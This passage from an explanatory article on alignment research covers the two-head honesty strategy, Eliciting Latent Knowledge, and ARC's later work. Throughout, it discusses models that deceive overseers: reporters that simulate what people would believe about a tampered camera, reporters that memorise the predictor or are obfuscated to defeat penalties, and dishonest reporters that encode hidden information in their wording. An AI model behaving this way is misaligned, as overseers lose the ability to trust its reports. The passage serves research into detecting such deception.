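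Hubinger's remedy for event avoidance builds on Christiano's use of a *stop gradient*, which treats the intended head's answers as fixed. Christiano had worried that this had no equivalent in a search over programs, but Hubinger found one. His procedure first draws a set of second-stage parameters uniformly, with no preference for simple ones, and then draws another set from the simplicity prior. The check uses the first set wherever Christiano would block the gradient and the other set everywhere else.

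The example of the people who never live for a million years shows why this helps. The old set already prevents the event in the parts of the check that depend on whether it happens, so the avoidance in the new set doesn't help the check pass, and the bits that specify that avoidance count in full. Hubinger calculated that this gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage over the event-avoiding one. He acknowledged that some events might save too many bits for a factor of two to be enough. He suspected that repeating the construction could make the factor as large as necessary, but he hadn't done that analysis.

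Another difficulty is the uniform draw, which Hubinger thought was probably impossible in a neural network because even drawing the weights uniformly favours simple functions. He hoped an ordinary stop gradient would have the same effect as the uniform draw, but had no strong justification for thinking so.

Hubinger thought the difficulty of specifying the exemption was the problem most likely to go away without any change to the prior, because it seemed to him that a simple test for what humans should understand ought to exist. Rocks for brains also requires that the test not depend on the human model at all. He suggested applying the agreement condition only to questions about "basic" facts, with a definition of "basic" that makes no reference to people, and said that finding one "doesn't actually seem that difficult". Earlier in the post, he had supposed that a test independent of the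 human model would have to be quite large, which would undo the defender's argument. His suggestion therefore assumes that a rough definition would be enough. That definition would also have to cover enough questions to recover the full 10,000 bits.

### Questions without a single honest answer

The strategy assumes that a question has one honest answer. A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted this for open-ended questions. Answering honestly involves working out what is true and then choosing which true thing to say. There is nothing to choose when the question is "How many chairs are in this room?", but "How should I go about designing a chair?" has an enormous number of true answers, and the best one depends on what the person asking cares about. If the heads have to agree on questions like this, the honest head must pick the same answer as a human would, which the commenter thought would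 require something equivalent to predicting the human.

Christiano replied that he would ask people whether one answer is much more wrong than another and train the model to avoid the definitely wrong ones, rather than train the honest head to reproduce particular answers. The agreement condition could also be softer, so that the honest head's answers only have to be plausible according to the other head. Relevance and usefulness could be dealt with afterwards, for instance through a debate about which answer is better, with the honest head supplying the facts. The commenter accepted the softer conditions but thought the same problem would arise in the debate, since a judge who is supposed to judge honestly might instead predict how humans would judge.

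Hubinger was more optimistic about generalization. He would train only on narrow questions where the heads should agree, then use the honest head on a wide range of questions outside the training data. He thought the hard part was becoming confident that training had found the intended model.

The commenter still doubted that narrow questions could teach a model enough. Such questions might teach it how to put a given fact into words, but not which of the facts it has deduced belong in the answer. If that choice is part of using language correctly, agreement on the small dataset won't recover all 10,000 bits, and Step 2 fails along with Step 1. The commenter also asked what an honest answer would be if Alice were mildly anxious or slightly distracted rather than blackmailed.

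This is a serious objection to the strategy as a general method for answering questions, but it barely affects the strategy's original purpose. Whether someone is blackmailing Alice and whether an intruder entered the data centre are both closed questions. Honest answers to closed questions would be very useful, although developers would still have to think of asking them. Christiano agreed that open questions raise many problems that need both theory and experiments, but he thought that more important problems were very likely to make the entire family of approaches fail.

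## The tie to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, and what became of the idea

By the time Scherlis published his explanation, Christiano had moved on to a broader problem called Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that its human supervisors can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem and was the first technical report from Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Scherlis considered the two problems similar but not quite the same. He wrote his explanation partly because Christiano had told him that the two-head algorithm would probably be useful to people working on ELK.

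### The diamond and the camera

In the ELK report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One sequence might put a fake picture in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond, and the predicted video would still look good. But the predictor could only predict that video by working out that the camera would show a fake, so that information is somewhere in its internal state.

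To get at this information, the developers add a *reporter*, which answers questions from the predictor's internal state. They train it on situations that people can label correctly, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters do equally well on this data. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and answers whether that position is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. It gives the wrong answer whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

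The predictor corresponds to the world model in the two-head strategy, and the reporter to an answer head. The direct translator is the same as the intended model, and the human simulator is close to the instrumental model. However, the instrumental model looks up what the labellers inside its world model would write, while the human simulator can use its own description of how people interpret video. This small difference is the main reason Christiano stopped working on the two-head algorithm in its original form.

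### When imitation is simpler without any people to copy

The two-head strategy assumes that the instrumental head is easy to add because the world model already includes a model of people. Later in 2021, Christiano described a case in which imitating people is easier than answering honestly, even if the model has no other use for a model of people.

He supposed that a person's world model consists of a set of possible histories, a probability for each one, and a rule for what a camera would record in each. The AI's world model has the same form but different histories, which might describe small moving parts where a person thinks of whole objects. Let c be the correct translation from the AI's histories to the person's. An honest model works out what happened in its own terms, applies c, and answers the question. An imitating model doesn't need c, because it predicts the video and then uses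 the probabilities in the person's world model to infer what happened.

Christiano then checked what the two-head algorithm would do here. In the first stage, the honest model now needs c as well as the rules of language. The imitating model can use the agreement condition too. It replaces c with a copy of the human world model, and can save more bits by requiring this copy to predict ordinary videos about as well as the AI's own world model does. Everything else is roughly the same for both.

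Suppose, with invented numbers, that c takes 30,000 bits and the human world model takes 40,000. If only one human world model in 2^25,000 predicts ordinary videos well enough, this requirement subtracts 25,000 bits from the imitating model's total, leaving it at 15,000 bits, compared with 30,000 for the honest model.

Christiano expected something like this because people may learn about the world by looking for simple models that predict well. In that case, a simplicity prior restricted to models that predict ordinary observations is already close to the best way to guess what people believe. Drawing c at random has no such advantage. He called this argument "kind of shaky" and thought c might turn out to be simple after all. So he didn't prove that the two-head algorithm fails in this case, but he lost his reason to think it works, which was that the honest head would make up for all the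 complexity it adds.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* records a week's work with Christiano on this case. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In the example, the AI models every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each square of 10 million by 10 million cells. They explain these counts with "still life" (which stays the same), "soup" (which keeps changing) and gliders (which travel across the grid). Suppose some soup regulates itself so that its number of live cells never changes. A person would call it still life, and so would a model that reasons from the person's observations, although the AI's simulation shows it is soup.

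The same post warns that a translation mapping every state to an empty grid perfectly passes a natural consistency test for c. The test is whether translating a state and then applying the human rules gives the same result as applying the real rules and then translating.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues explained why they no longer concentrated on reporters that reuse the predictor's model of people. Techniques that prevent this reuse don't stop a reporter from modelling people on its own, which may still be simpler than answering honestly. They considered this problem harder and more general, because it can arise even if the predictor doesn't contain a model of people. They called the change of focus a small step forward.

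### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

The ELK report contains a strategy closely related to the two-head strategy, in which the reporter offsets its own complexity by narrowing down the predictor instead of the human model.

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so its answers would become gibberish if someone rearranged those variables. The human simulator only reads the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor that produces a plausible one. A reporter that works with few predictors therefore contains a lot of information about the real predictor, and the developers can subtract this information from the reporter's complexity penalty.

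The penalty that training tries to minimise is

L(predictor) − L(best alternative predictor) + size of the reporter.

L adds the size of a predictor to a measure of how badly it fits with the reporter. Size is the sum of the squared parameters, which again stands in for bits. To measure the fit, the procedure has the predictor generate a video, asks a person for a question about it, and scores how implausible the reporter's answer looks to that person.

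The second term comes from a search that starts from the real predictor and looks for the predictor with the lowest L when paired with the same reporter. This alternative doesn't have to predict the real world. If both predictors fit the reporter well, the difference between the first two terms is the number of bits in the real predictor beyond those it needed to fit the reporter. The last term penalizes the reporter's own bits.

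In this invented example, the direct translator takes 20,000 bits and the human simulator takes 8,000. The table shows the penalty for a predictor of 50,000 bits and for one of 3,000. It also includes the counterexample from the ELK report, a human simulator that has memorised the predictor.

| Reporter | Penalty, 50,000-bit predictor | Penalty, 3,000-bit predictor |
|---|---|---|
| direct translator | 50,000 − 15,000 + 20,000 = 55,000 | at least 3,000 − 3,000 + 20,000 = 20,000 |
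| human simulator | 50,000 − 1,000 + 8,000 = 57,000 | 3,000 − 1,000 + 8,000 = 10,000 |
| human simulator that memorises the predictor | 50,000 − 50,000 + 58,000 = 58,000 | 3,000 − 3,000 + 11,000 = 11,000 |

With the large predictor, the direct translator wins because any predictor that fits it needs at least 15,000 bits, while a 1,000-bit predictor is enough to fit the human simulator. With the small predictor, the direct translator loses badly. The search can always return the real predictor, so the amount subtracted from the reporter's 20,000 bits can't exceed the real predictor's size, which is 3,000 bits.

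The memorising simulator answers as a person would if the predictor is the one it expects, and gives nonsense answers otherwise. It fits exactly one predictor, so the first two terms cancel. Recognising the predictor takes almost no extra computation, since the reporter can check one random detail of it before each answer. But the reporter has to store a description of the predictor, so it does slightly worse than the plain human simulator in the table. The memorising simulator still rules out an obvious repair, doubling the weight on the difference between the first two terms. That would raise the direct translator's penalty with the large predictor to 90,000, while the memorising simulator's would stay at 58,000. Christiano and colleagues say that the weight on this difference has to equal the weight on the reporter's size.

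A predictor can be easy to describe and still be enormous when it runs. A model of physics might apply a few laws to a huge number of atoms, and a Game of Life predictor needs only three rules however large the grid is. The direct translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects that people recognise, because it has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. The rules that people use to predict how objects behave grow more slowly, so with large enough objects the human simulator is simpler.

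One objection is that a real predictor must also encode how the world starts out, including what people are like, and that takes a lot of bits. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would help, because a human simulator describes how people answer questions as completely as a direct translator does, so it would get the same credit for that part of the predictor. They did not consider the question fully settled.

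The search for an alternative predictor also has problems. A reporter could lower its penalty by making the search so hard that the search gets stuck at the real predictor. Christiano and colleagues suggested measuring how much the reporter helps to compress each training step, instead of the finished predictor. The search might also find a predictor that gives no chance to anything interesting ever happening, since such a predictor is simple and fits nearly every reporter. To rule this out, the fit would have to include conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to be missing if a thief has entered.

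### The prize entries

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ways to solve ELK. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal earned a prize if ARC thought it survived all the counterexamples published by then. Winning a prize did not mean that a proposal solved ELK, and ARC described new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

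Two entries tried to repair the penalty for working with many predictors by also penalising any reporter that someone could easily change into one that works with many predictors. This catches the simplest memorising simulator, because deleting its check leaves an ordinary human simulator.

ARC replied that the bad reporter could be obfuscated. Cryptographers think it plausible that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can do anything with it except run it. If the check and the simulator are scrambled together, removing the check is as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. The scrambled reporter is larger than the original, but it is still simpler than a direct translator if direct translation is complicated enough. This is a worst-case argument, and it gives no reason to think that gradient descent would produce such a reporter. But ARC wanted a method that works however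 the predictor and reporter turn out, so it rejected the repair because such a reporter was possible.

The most popular prizewinning approach trained the reporter to be useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can still pass on useful information by encoding it in the wording of its answers, or in made-up details about things the video doesn't show, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

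### Filling in the reporter, and asking why it is consistent

Christiano and colleagues considered two other uses of consistency more promising, and one of them directly generalises the two-head strategy. Training would specify only part of the reporter, then fill in the rest so that its answers are consistent with what people already believe. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. Specifying exactly which arrangements of quarks are diamonds would take many bits. But it might be enough to say that a diamond is *some* type of arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then to search for a type that fits. The other facts that people know about diamonds would follow without more bits.

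This helps most when the predictor is simple, which is when penalizing reporters that work with many predictors fails, so the two methods might work together. But the first part of the reporter has to exclude human simulators. Otherwise the search will find one, since "whatever a person would call a diamond" also fits everything people believe about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether any simple description excludes human simulators.

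In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about an approach that looks at *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room now to be there a minute later. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor represents a diamond that stays put, while the human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. A training procedure that could tell these reasons apart could reject the human simulator, even if both reporters gave identical answers. But they admitted that they had no good account of what a "reason" is.

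They also said that if someone handed them a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if *any* of them reported tampering. This makes sense only if nothing in training rewards the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

### From reasons to estimation

The attempt to say what a reason is became a large part of ARC's later work. In November 2022 ARC published a paper on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything, for instance by treating two events as independent until someone points out a connection. Christiano wrote about *mechanistic anomaly detection* the same month, according to LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a list of posts on the subject up to May 2025. The aim is to notice when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. In the vault, the predicted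 video usually shows a diamond because there is a diamond. If it shows one because of a fake picture, the explanation for the ordinary cases no longer applies. Noticing this doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts, so the method might avoid the need for a direct translator.

The Alignment Research Center later described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which proves that programs behave as intended. In spring 2025 David Matolcsi published three posts on obstacles to this agenda, covering searching for explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating very small probabilities.

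ARC has since reorganised its work around the *matching sampling principle*. Anyone can estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on many random inputs. ARC wants methods that use the network's internal structure to do at least as well with the same amount of computation. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor, describes this as a shift away from ELK, which the visitor had found sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), published by ARC, credits the principle with producing many concrete technical problems and adds that earlier public accounts leave out much of what is now central. ARC and the company AIcrowd have also launched a contest to improve ARC's estimates for networks with random weights.

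The current work is still linked to the ELK report, in which the simplest possible reason for a reporter's consistency was "just because", meaning that someone had run the whole computation on many inputs and checked. The current work tries to find explanations that do at least as well as this method. Such explanations would matter most for rare disasters, since a model that fails on one input in a billion will probably pass any test on random inputs. But the work studies random networks, which are still far from a reporter that tells people a diamond has been stolen.

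### No implementation, and ELK in 2026

The two-head algorithm seems to have no published implementation. Christiano had said that if the ideas proved important, readers could expect a later post with a simpler algorithm and working code. He also planned a longer post on how to do the optimisation efficiently. The LessWrong list includes Scherlis's explanation and several later posts by Christiano, but neither of the two posts he described. The lack of experiments is not evidence that the algorithm fails in practice.

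Other groups turned ELK into experiments on language models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project builds on Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues that searches a model's internal state for a feature that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. This is also a consistency condition, and it has a familiar weakness. The probabilities a person assigns to a statement and its negation also roughly add up to one, so a feature that represents what people believe could meet the condition as well as one that represents what the model believes.

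In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues formalised ELK with causal diagrams, and defined an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. They proved that if the people judging the answers make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, then every model that does as well as possible in training is a human simulator. This generalises Christiano's worry about wrong labels. Their impossibility theorem for perfect labels assumes that training is indifferent between all models that perform equally well. The two-head strategy is an attempt to break this indifference, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

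Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes world-model mismatch, the case that led Christiano from the two-head algorithm to ELK. They list it as future work.
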